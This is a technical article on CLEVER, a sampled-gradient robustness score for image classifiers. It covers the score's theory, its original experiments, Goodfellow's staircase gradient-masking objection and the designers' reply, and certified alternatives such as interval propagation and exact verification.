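For Inception-v3, one batch took 8.9 seconds on one graphics processor, so 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for one image and one rival class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

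### A worked example

Take a classifier with one input and let its margin at a signed distance $t$ from the original input be

$$g(t) = 1 - 2t^2.$$

The margin reaches zero at $t = 0.707$, which is the minimum distortion. With $R = 1$, the algorithm samples $t$ between −1 and 1. The steepness at a sampled point is $4|t|$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. The probability that all 1,024 values in a batch are below $y$ is

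$$\left(\frac{y}{4}\right)^{1024} \approx \exp\!\left[-\frac{4-y}{0.0039}\right],$$

a reverse Weibull distribution with $a = 4$, $b = 0.0039$ and $c = 1$. Batch maxima average 3.996, and the fit puts the end point very close to 4. The score is $1/4 = 0.25$, a correct lower bound but a loose one, because the steepest slope is at the edge of the ball and the margin is almost flat at the start.

A smaller ball would give a better bound here. With $R = 0.5$, the steepest slope is 2, so the bound becomes $\min(1/2, 0.5) = 0.5$. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem takes the best bound over all radii, whereas CLEVER uses a single radius.

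Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, propose a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the gradient at the input itself and estimates the largest curvature in the ball. If $b$ is now the size of that gradient and $a$ the largest curvature, the bound is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\,g(x)}}{a},\; R\right).$$

In the example $b = 0$ and $a = 4$, so the bound is $\sqrt{8}/4 = 0.707$, exactly the minimum distortion. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network the gain was much smaller. Against the runner-up class, the second-order score averaged 0.026 and the original 0.024, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distortion of 0.101. The second-order score is still an estimate, because the largest curvature also comes from samples.

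### Where the proof ends

The theorem holds for the true $L$ or any larger number, but its proof does not cover the fitted end point $a$, which may be smaller than $L$. If $a$ is too large, the score is still a valid lower bound, though lower than necessary, but if $a$ is too small, the score may exceed the minimum distortion. Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER's estimates of $L$ with exact values for small networks and found them 37 per cent too low on average in one test and 28 per cent too high in another.

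Extreme value theory gives the possible shapes of the limiting distribution if a limit exists, but not how large a batch must be for the limit to be a good description. A finite maximum also does not strictly rule out the Gumbel family. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each of a finite number of regions, so its norm takes only finitely many values. No such limit exists in that case, because sufficiently large batches would all contain the single largest value. A smooth curve may still fit well because a real network has so many regions, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

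CLEVER's designers tested the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the 500 batch maxima depart from the fitted curve. For every combination of network, norm and rival class, the test accepted the curve for at least 93.3 per cent of images, and usually for more than 99 per cent. If the curve were correct and had been chosen without using the maxima, about 5 per cent of images should fail by chance. Fewer usually failed, probably because the curve was fitted to the same maxima it was tested against, which makes the test more lenient.

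Even a perfect fit describes only the gradients that the algorithm sampled. Suppose that the margin in the example drops by an extra 2 between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.1000001$ and has the same slope as before everywhere else. The minimum distortion is now about 0.1. The drop occupies one part in 20 million of the interval, so with probability 97.5 per cent none of the 512,000 samples falls on it. In that case the sampled gradients, the fitted curve and the test result are the same as before, and the score is still 0.25, two and a half times the minimum distortion. With the true $L$ of about 20 million, the theorem gives a bound of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is correct but too small to be useful.

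In a space with many dimensions, random sampling can miss a steep region even if the region is not thin. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* proves in an appendix that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the chance of sampling a given gradient norm is proportional to the volume of the regions that have it. There is a 60 per cent chance that all 512,000 samples miss a region that fills a millionth of the ball. The points close to the image fill far less than that. In a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the share of the volume within distance $r$ of the centre is $(r/R)^d$, and a CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$ values. With $R = 5$, only about 4 in $10^{14}$ uniformly drawn points lie within 4.95 of the image in $\ell_2$.

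Nearly every gradient in the estimate therefore comes from an image with a perturbation of length between 4.95 and 5. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the original experiments with an average perturbation of length 0.195. The score can still be informative if the network is about as steep far from the image as it is nearby, which may be true of ordinary networks. A network that is steep only near its training images would violate this assumption, and checking the fit or sampling more batches probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

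*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls CLEVER an estimator of the lower bound, but also credits it with strong theoretical guarantees, which only the theorem has. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the objection, calling it a soundness problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents CLEVER as an attack-independent way to estimate robustness.

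### The original experiments

CLEVER's designers compared the score with two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and iterative FGSM, on eleven networks. Four were trained on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Each set of four included a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One defended version used defensive distillation, and the other used bounded ReLUs, whose output is capped at a fixed value. The remaining three networks were the ImageNet classifiers ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet.

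Both attacks fooled every network on every image tested. These are the average $\ell_2$ results for untargeted attacks on 100 images from each of the smaller datasets:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner's distortion | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | 1.337 | 0.833 |
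| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLUs | 0.159 | 0.045 |

All eight scores were below the attack's distortion, as they should be. The three ImageNet classifiers' scores were also below the attack's distortion on average. With random target classes, their scores were between 0.299 and 0.466, and the attack's distortions were between 0.595 and 0.647.

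Distillation raised the CIFAR-10 score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the attack's distortion from 0.195 to 0.285. CLEVER's designers took such increases as a sign that the defence had made the network more resilient. The distilled network's larger logits cannot explain the higher score, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both $g$ and $L$ by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged. The agreement between score and attack is therefore some evidence of a real gain, but not proof, because the attack may have worked less well on the distilled network, and the samples may have underestimated its steepest slope by more than they did the original network's.

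The evidence for bounded ReLUs is weaker. On CIFAR-10 both the CLEVER score and the attack's distortion fell, and CLEVER's designers concluded that the defence was ineffective. On MNIST the score rose from 0.721 to 0.833 while the distortion fell from 1.500 to 1.337, yet they counted this as an improvement in robustness.

### Scores above known distortions

In targeted tests, where the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, some of the scores were too high. The designers used 500 images per network for the smaller datasets and three targets per image: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up. Five of the 33 average $\ell_2$ scores exceeded the average distortion that Carlini and Wagner's attack had already achieved:

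| Network | Target class | Carlini and Wagner's distortion | CLEVER score | Images with an accepted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 | 93.3% |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 | 96.8% |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 | 97.6% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 | 100% |

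A lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful adversarial perturbation, so if every score were a lower bound, the average score could not exceed the average distortion. It does in each of these five rows, so at least one image in each row has a score that is not a lower bound, and the algorithm underestimated $L$ for that image. The two networks with one hidden layer passed the test of fit on every image.

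Bounded ReLUs raised the MNIST score from 1.257 to 3.312 when the target was the least likely class, while the attack's distortion barely changed, from 2.377 to 2.349. A bounded ReLU has zero slope above its cap, so many units may have been flat at the sampled points. That would make the estimate of $L$ too small, but the experiments did not test this explanation. This network's score also changed more with the number of batches than the other networks' scores did. The designers recommend doubling the number of batches to see whether a score changes. This can detect an unstable estimate, but not a steep region that the larger sample also misses.

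For ImageNet, they also counted individual images. Inception-v3's $\ell_2$ score exceeded the distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack on 25 per cent of images with the least likely class as target, 23 per cent with a random class and 15 per cent with the runner-up. For the other two classifiers, the share was at most 4 per cent. No score exceeded the distortion of iterated FGSM, but on Inception-v3 that attack needed perturbations more than three times as large as Carlini and Wagner's. An overestimate can be detected only if an attack finds a perturbation smaller than the score, so at least 25 per cent of Inception-v3's scores for the least likely class were too high. Inception-v3 also passed the test of fit on every image.

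CLEVER's designers concluded that the score was accurate for most images. They noted that where it was too high on Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack's distortion by only a fairly small amount. That is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as a rough gauge of robustness, but a score even slightly above the distortion of a successful attack is not a lower bound. The designers had rejected an older way of estimating $L$, from the slopes between pairs of sampled points, because its scores greatly exceeded the distortions that attacks had found. CLEVER's scores exceeded them less often and by much less.

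They also suggested using the score to check attacks, since a large gap between the score and the smallest distortion an attack finds may mean that a better attack exists. It may also mean that the score is far too low. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which shares four authors with the original CLEVER paper, compared both values with the exact minimum distortions for an MNIST network small enough for these to be computed. The exact $\ell_\infty$ minimum averaged 0.078, compared with 0.081 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.043 for CLEVER, so almost all of the gap came from the score being too low.

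## The staircase counterexample to CLEVER and its authors' reply

In CLEVER's original experiments, the scores that were too high averaged at most 2.3 times the distortion that an attack had already achieved. In 2018, Goodfellow described a theoretical model for which the excess is limited only by $R$, the cap that the algorithm places on every score. His report contains no experiments.

### A staircase in front of a fragile network

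The argument starts with an ordinary undefended classifier $f$, which small perturbations easily fool. Goodfellow puts a staircase function in front of it, so that the model computes $f(h(x))$ with

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c},$$

where $c$ is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With $c = 255$, the staircase rounds each pixel to a level that an 8-bit image would use anyway, so the model's predictions on ordinary images stay the same.

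The derivative of $h$ is zero except at the jumps, and a randomly drawn point has no chance of landing exactly on a jump. All 512,000 gradients that CLEVER samples are therefore zero, and so is its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER divides the margin by this estimate. The quotient grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, and the cap reduces it to $R$. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in the original experiments, a score of $R = 5$ would be more than 25 times 0.195, the average distortion with which Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the network without a staircase.

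### Ramps that satisfy the theorem

CLEVER's theorem covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. A staircase function has none because it jumps at each step, so one could dismiss the example as outside the method's scope. Goodfellow anticipated this objection and replaced each jump with a short linear ramp. The new function is Lipschitz continuous, and as the ramps get narrower, the probability that a fixed number of samples includes a nonzero gradient approaches zero.

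Narrowing the ramps shrinks the theorem's bound but raises the CLEVER score. Let $d$ be the fraction of each step that the ramp takes up. The ramp has to climb a full step within that fraction, so its slope is $1/d$. The true Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to $1/d$, and the theorem's bound shrinks in proportion to $d$. The bound remains correct but becomes too small to be useful. The sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant becomes zero once every sample misses the ramps, and the score rises to $R$.

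The one-dimensional staircase classifier described earlier shows the size of the effect. It rounds its input up to the next tenth, its margin at 0.495 is 1, and its label changes just above 0.5. With ramps, the margin falls at a rate of $20/d$ wherever it falls at all, so the theorem gives a bound of $d/20$. The label changes halfway up the ramp that begins at 0.5, which puts the minimum distortion at $0.005 + 0.05d$. With $R = 0.1$ and 512,000 samples:

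| Ramp's share of each step, $d$ | Minimum distortion | Bound from the theorem | Chance that all samples miss the ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.00505 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 60% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 99.95% |

In the first two rows, many samples land on ramps and the score is close to the theorem's bound. In the last row, the score is almost certainly 0.1, twenty times the minimum distortion. In between, the score depends on whether any sample happens to land on a ramp. At $d = 1.35 \times 10^{-6}$ there is a 50% chance that none does, so two runs on the same model could return about 0.00000007 and 0.1.

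### How narrow the ramps must be for an image

An image gives the samples many more chances to hit a ramp, because every pixel value passes through its own copy of the staircase. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the gradient is zero only if all of them miss. In a ball much wider than a step, each value is about equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, so the probability that 512,000 samples all have zero gradients is

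$$(1-d)^{512{,}000 \times 3{,}072} \approx e^{-1.57 \times 10^9\, d}.$$

This equals one half at $d \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-10}$. For a 99 per cent chance of missing every ramp, $d$ has to be about $6 \times 10^{-12}$.

With 255 steps, a ramp with $d = 4.4 \times 10^{-10}$ is $1.7 \times 10^{-12}$ wide. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, some 34,000 times the ramp's width. In 32-bit arithmetic, a pixel could almost never take a value on a ramp, so the function would behave like the original staircase. In 64-bit arithmetic, about 15,000 numbers near 1 would fit on each ramp, so one could build the model.

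Wider ramps lower the score instead. For a ramp near 1 to contain even one 32-bit number, $d$ must be about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Nearly 5 per cent of the samples would then have at least one pixel value on a ramp, where the slope for that pixel is about 66,000 times the undefended network's. If the network's gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, one such value makes the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm more than a thousand times as large. The fitted end point cannot be below the largest sampled gradient norm, so the score would fall to less than a thousandth of the undefended network's.

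Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps a fifth as wide as a step. With ramps that wide, about 600 pixel values in every sample would be on ramps, and the $\ell_2$ score would drop by roughly half. The drawing therefore shows the shape of the function but is not an example of an inflated score. The ramps are there to prove that Lipschitz continuity alone does not make the estimate reliable. In 32-bit software, the plain staircase is the more realistic danger, and designers had already used it in bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding.

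### Finite precision and failures without a warning

Goodfellow then argued that every computed function is a staircase. A computer rounds all results to a finite number of bits, so a computed function either stays constant or changes in jumps. No real program can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Rounding does not generally remove a network's gradients, so this argument is too broad if taken literally. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of the network's operations rather than measuring how the rounded output changes between neighbouring numbers. For a ReLU or a matrix multiplication, these derivatives are usually far from zero even if the output is rounded. All eleven networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had average scores below the cap, so rounding had not removed all their gradients.

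Goodfellow's stronger, more specific example is a saturated sigmoid unit, whose derivative can round to zero. Backpropagation then returns a zero gradient even though the function is mathematically smooth. As evidence, he cited Brendel and Bethge's results on a network trained with a saturation penalty. Neither he nor CLEVER's designers computed a CLEVER score for that network.

CLEVER has no check that detects a loss of gradient. Goodfellow accepted that someone who knows the cause can work around it, for instance by removing the staircase, and may then get a reasonable estimate. But someone who sees only a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

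A careful user would notice a full staircase, because all the samples are zero and the score is exactly $R$. Partial masking is harder to notice. Suppose the staircase covers a random 99 per cent of the pixels. If the gradient was spread evenly across the pixels before, its $\ell_2$ length falls to about $\sqrt{0.01}$, or a tenth, of its original value, and the score rises tenfold. Every sampled gradient is still nonzero, and the batch maxima may fit the reverse Weibull curve just as well. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the score would rise from 0.072 to about 0.72, which would look like a large gain in robustness.

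### The reply

CLEVER's designers replied in a notice in the public code repository, huanzhang12's *CLEVER*. They thanked Goodfellow but called his comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". They rejected the claim about digital computers as incorrect, because packages such as TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation. Weng and colleagues gave a fuller answer in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which they published with the IEEE in November 2018.

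Weng and colleagues make four points in their reply. CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated final layer does not affect it. It samples gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so some of the samples are likely to fall outside any small region around the input where gradients are masked. If a model contains a transformation without a useful derivative, the evaluator can apply BPDA. Finally, CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know how their networks process an input. Weng and colleagues take Goodfellow's concern to be about black-box attacks, which estimate gradients from small differences between outputs.

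To apply BPDA, they draw a point $x$ from the ball, pass it through the transformation to get $h(x)$, and compute the classifier's gradient at $h(x)$. They use the norm of that gradient as the sample and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The huanzhang12 repository has included this option since August 2018 for bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and PNG compression.

For their experiment they used a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, 100 validation images and 200 batches of 1,024 samples. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero, which is a staircase with eight levels. The other was JPEG compression at a quality of 75. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ scores, together with the average distortion that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on the same images:

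| Target class | Attack's distortion | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19 to 28 per cent rather than raising them towards the cap. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not increase the network's intrinsic robustness and that their results resolve Goodfellow's concerns.

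The first conclusion agrees with Athalye and colleagues, whose attacks broke both kinds of transformation. But the experiment would have given a similar result for almost any transformation that changes the image only slightly. BPDA takes its gradients from the same classifier at nearly the same images, so the score can hardly differ much from the undefended network's score. The score could therefore stay about the same even if a transformation made the network harder or easier to fool. In their notes in the huanzhang12 repository, the designers also tell users to expect roughly the same score, but their reason is that input transformations do not increase a model's intrinsic robustness and that BPDA can break them.

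The published scores also don't establish what caused the drop. Rounding and compression degrade the image, which can reduce the margin, and the gradients may have been steeper at the transformed images. Weng and colleagues give only one attack distortion for each target class, so readers can't compare each transformed model's score with a separate attack on that model.

### Where the substitute gives the wrong distance

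Unlike the DenseNet experiment, the one-dimensional staircase allows a comparison with the true minimum distortion, which is 0.005. With $R = 0.1$, plain CLEVER gives 0.1. BPDA replaces the staircase's derivative with 1, so every sampled slope is 20 and the score is $1/20 = 0.05$, which is better but still ten times too high. With the usual $R = 5$, BPDA would lower the score much more, from 5 to 0.05, but the remaining error would be the same.

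The error comes from treating the staircase as if it were the identity. An input just below a jump has to move only a little for $h$ to rise by a full step, whereas the substitute assumes that $h$ rises only as much as the input does. If $w$ is the width of a step, then

$$|h(x+\delta) - h(x)| < |\delta| + w.$$

Let $g$ be the margin at the input and $L$ the classifier's true Lipschitz constant over the values that $h$ can reach. The label is guaranteed to stay the same only for input changes up to $g/L - w$. CLEVER with BPDA estimates $g/L$ and omits $w$. In the example, $g/L$ is 0.05 and $w$ is 0.1, so $g/L - w$ is negative and there is no guarantee.

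For an image with $n$ pixel values, the omitted term can be as large as $w\sqrt{n}$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. With 255 steps and 3,072 values that is 0.217, three times the score of the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The true error would usually be smaller, because the worst case requires every value to cross a jump in the most harmful direction. But the worst case is more plausible than it sounds, because the pixel values of an 8-bit image are whole multiples of $1/255$, and Goodfellow's formula puts each of them exactly at the edge of a step. If the model accepts real-valued inputs, an attacker could brighten any set of pixels by a full level with an arbitrarily small change.

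BPDA is safer to use in an attack than in a robustness score such as CLEVER. An attack runs the real model on the altered image, so a poor substitute can make the attack fail but cannot produce a false success. CLEVER calculates a distance from the substitute's gradients and does not test whether the model's label stays the same within that distance.

The algorithm already runs the network at every sampled point, so it could partially test the score by recording the labels, with little extra computation. In the example, the model misclassifies 45 per cent of the sampled points that lie within 0.05 of the input, so recording the labels would show that the score is wrong. For an image, this test would rarely catch an error, because random perturbations seldom change the label even when an adversarial perturbation of the same size exists.

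Weng and colleagues' second-order score, which uses the margin's curvature as well as its slope, has the same problem. Both are zero at almost every point on a staircase, so the formula again gives a number limited only by $R$. If the ramps had smoothly rounded corners, the theorem behind the score would apply, but its bound would also shrink in proportion to $d$ as the curvature in the corners grew.

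The score was also not consistently higher than the original on a network without masking, a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations. It averaged 0.051 for the least likely class, compared with 0.057 for the original, and 0.036 for a random class, compared with 0.049. For the runner-up class, it was higher than the original on 82 per cent of images.

### Whether white-box access answers the objection

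Goodfellow's argument needs only the model's gradient at sampled points, which is zero for a staircase however much the evaluator knows. His report does not mention black-box attacks or gradients estimated from differences. In the version with ramps, every operation has a derivative and backpropagation returns the correct gradient at every sampled point, but that gradient is nearly always zero. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but here backpropagation works and the score is still wrong.

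A black-box evaluator might even do better in this case. Moving the input by a full step, from 0.495 to 0.595, would lower the margin from 1 to −1. Dividing that change by the distance would give −20, the staircase's average slope, which the exact derivative misses.

White-box access helps because it lets the evaluator look for the staircase and replace it. Goodfellow had already allowed for this when he wrote that a user who knows the cause may get a reasonable estimate. The two sides therefore agree about masking that the evaluator knows of and can work around. They disagree about whether CLEVER can be trusted when the evaluator lacks that knowledge, and here the objection stands. Athalye and colleagues studied nine uncertified defences from a 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box security, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The designers of those seven knew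 exactly how their defences worked, but this did not ensure that anyone noticed the effect on the gradients.

Even after noticing the masking, the evaluator has to find a good substitute for the layer that causes it. Gomes describes designing an attack for a network with suspected masking as time-consuming and often far from obvious. Anyone who adapts CLEVER to such a network faces the same task. If the masking arose during training, there may be no single layer to replace.

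The other parts of the reply cover some of these cases. Using logits removes the problem of a saturated softmax but does not help with saturated hidden units, the case that Goodfellow cited. Wide sampling helps if the gradient vanishes only close to the image, but not on a staircase, which is flat everywhere. Wide sampling can also do harm, since nearly all the samples lie far from the image and may miss a steep region next to it.

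CLEVER has one advantage over gradient attacks that neither side mentions. It uses the length of each gradient and ignores its direction. A network whose gradients are long but point the wrong way can defeat FGSM, but its long gradients would still lower its CLEVER score. In the one-step-trained ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the gradients at the images were longer than an ordinary network's. The noise from random layers also tends to make each sampled gradient longer. Goodfellow's definition of masking includes gradients that are small, noisy or misdirected, but CLEVER is inflated when the sampled gradients are too short. His conclusion that CLEVER shares the flaw of attack-based testing is therefore too broad if it covers all three.

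*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, another paper by the designers from the same year, describes the score more cautiously, as an estimate of a lower bound "without certificates". It also gives some evidence for the score on networks with no masking defence. On a second small MNIST network, as on the one described earlier, the average score (0.039) was well below the exact $\ell_\infty$ minimum (0.068).

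### How researchers use the score now

Researchers still use CLEVER to compare models quickly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, use it as a baseline for a new score that compares the outlines in an image with the places where the model's gradient is strongest. Ranking 14 image classifiers with ten images each took four minutes on one processor with CLEVER and 18 seconds with the new score. Across eight test conditions, the new score put pairs of models in the same order as attacks did in 84 per cent of cases, more than 9 percentage points better than the strongest older method.

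The new score also depends on gradients, but takes them from the cross-entropy loss instead of the logits, so a saturated softmax could affect it even where CLEVER would be unaffected. Wang and colleagues present the new score as a first stage of evaluation that attacks or formal certification can follow, and do not claim a guarantee.

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the first- and second-order scores to predict how much computation an attack will need to remove a person from a vision system's output. It explicitly does not treat the result as a certified distance. Masking matters less for this purpose because gradient attacks do need more computation against a model with masked gradients.

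In comparisons of this kind, a small cap on CLEVER scores limits how far masking can inflate them, but it can also make robust and masked models indistinguishable. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) computes CLEVER on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the cap, which is the maximum radius, set to 0.1 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The four MNIST networks in the original experiments had average untargeted scores between 0.72 and 0.87 with a cap of 5. With a cap of 0.1, nearly all of their images would probably have scored 0.1, and so would those of a fragile network masked by a staircase.

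Some researchers still treat the estimate as a guarantee. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVER among "certified robustness metrics". The CLEVER scores were below 1.5 for classes of network traffic in which attackers scan for weaknesses, and above 8 for attempts to guess passwords. Adversarial attacks reduced detection quality by up to 78 per cent for the scanning classes and by 0.04 per cent for password guessing. The scores therefore indicated which classes were more vulnerable, but they did not prove that 8 was a safe distance.

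One of the three models in the same study, a random forest, is a practical counterpart to Goodfellow's staircase. A random forest combines many decision trees that compare features with fixed thresholds, so its output changes only in jumps and its derivative is zero everywhere else. Raj and colleagues attacked the forest with examples computed on a convolutional network. At the smallest budget they tested, these examples cut its accuracy by about 73 points from 99.98 per cent. Plain CLEVER would sample only zero gradients from such a forest and give it the highest possible score.

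## Certificates that do not rely on sampled gradients

A sound certificate proves a claim about every input in a region, for instance that the margin stays positive everywhere within 0.01 of an image. Zero gradients at sampled points therefore cannot inflate it the way they inflate CLEVER's score for a random forest. If masking makes a model harder to analyse, the proved bound gets smaller or the proof fails, so any error understates the model's robustness.

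### Interval propagation

The simplest such method, *interval propagation*, runs the model on ranges instead of numbers. For a layer $z = Wx + b$, it computes the lowest value of each output from the lower ends of inputs that have positive weights and the upper ends of inputs that have negative weights. For an increasing function such as a ReLU, it applies the function to the two ends of the input range to get the ends of the output range. The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the model.

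The one-dimensional staircase classifier from earlier rounds its input up to the next tenth and has a minimum distortion of 0.005 at $x = 0.495$. Interval propagation gives these ranges for a radius just below that distance and one just above it:

| Step | Radius 0.004 | Radius 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 0.491 to 0.499 | 0.489 to 0.501 |
| $10x$ | 4.91 to 4.99 | 4.89 to 5.01 |
| Rounded up | 5 | 5 to 6 |
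| $h(x)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Margin $11 - 20h(x)$ | 1 | −1 to 1 |

At radius 0.004 the margin is 1 for every allowed input, which proves that the label cannot change. At 0.006 the range includes negative values, so there is correctly no certificate, because the model misclassifies 0.501. The calculation never uses a derivative. The jump that CLEVER's samples miss appears in the third row, where a single value becomes a range. Replacing the jumps with narrow ramps barely changes the result, because interval propagation bounds the margin directly. The same replacement reduced the bound from CLEVER's theorem to almost nothing, because that theorem relies on a bound on the slope.

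The result is exact here because $x$ enters the formula only once. In a network, the same input reaches the margin through many units, and interval propagation treats their ranges as if they could vary independently. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of $x - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, which is always 0, although interval subtraction returns the range from −1 to 1. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) notes that such overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, so for deep networks the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

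### Linear relaxation and exact verification

Other methods give tighter bounds at a higher cost. A small constructed network with four ReLUs allows a comparison. Let its margin be

$$g(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $1 + |x|$. The margin is never below 1, so no perturbation of the input $x = 0$ changes the label. Interval propagation with radius $r$ lets both negative terms reach $-r$ at once, which can't happen. It concludes only that the margin is at least $1 - 2r$ and certifies radii below 0.5.

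*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the input by bounding it between straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, its output satisfies

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, the upper lines for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are $(x+r)/2$ and $(-x+r)/2$. The $x$ terms cancel and the sum is $r$ instead of $2r$, so the margin is at least $1 - r$ and the certified radius doubles to 1. The bound is still loose because the lines allow the two units to add up to $r$ at $x = 0$, where both are zero.

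*Exact verification*, also called complete verification, removes this slack by considering separately the cases in which each ReLU is on or off. In each case the network is linear and easy to analyse. The example has only two cases, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$, and the margin is at least 1 in both, so the label is safe at any radius. A network with $k$ undecided ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ cases. MIPVerify, which Tjeng and colleagues published in 2019, encodes them with a variable $a$ for each undecided ReLU that must be 0 or 1:

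$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le ua, \quad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

These constraints force the output $y$ to equal $z$ when $a = 1$ and 0 when $a = 0$. If $a$ may take any value from 0 to 1, they reduce to the straight lines of the relaxation. A standard optimisation program then searches for an input within the budget that has a negative margin. Any such input is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate.

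MIPVerify first tries to show that each ReLU is always on or always off, which removes its variable. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) says that MIPVerify checks this with interval arithmetic, then a linear relaxation, and only then the full problem with a time limit. MIPVerify is still so slow that Jia and Rinard tested only 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. The verifier took most of the running time even on networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

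They also ran CROWN, a linear-relaxation method by several of CLEVER's designers, on the 32 MNIST images, and it certified 29. They then darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, and CROWN certified none of these versions. The relaxation was therefore tight enough to certify most images far from the decision boundary, but too loose for those close to it.

### Proved Lipschitz bounds

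CLEVER's theorem gives a valid certificate if a proved upper bound replaces the estimated Lipschitz constant. The simplest such bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. Computing this product takes little compute for a network of any size, but the bound is loose when some layers stretch the change by less than their norms or some ReLUs block it. In the example, the layers have norms of $\sqrt{10}$ and 2, so the bound is about 6.3, although the slope is never steeper than 1.

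A tighter method applies interval arithmetic to the derivatives. Each undecided ReLU has a derivative between 0 and 1, which bounds the example's slope by 3. Bhowmick and colleagues' LipBaB starts from such a bound and splits the region wherever a ReLU is undecided, until the bound is exact. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. In the example, one split at $x = 0$ gives the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

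| Method | Bound on the slope | Certified radius at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Interval arithmetic on derivatives | 3 | 0.33 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| Interval propagation | not needed | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation | not needed | 1 |
| Exact verification | not needed | no limit |

Even with the exact Lipschitz constant, the theorem certifies a radius of only 1. Its bound has to hold even if the margin falls at the steepest rate the constant permits, but this margin rises in both directions.

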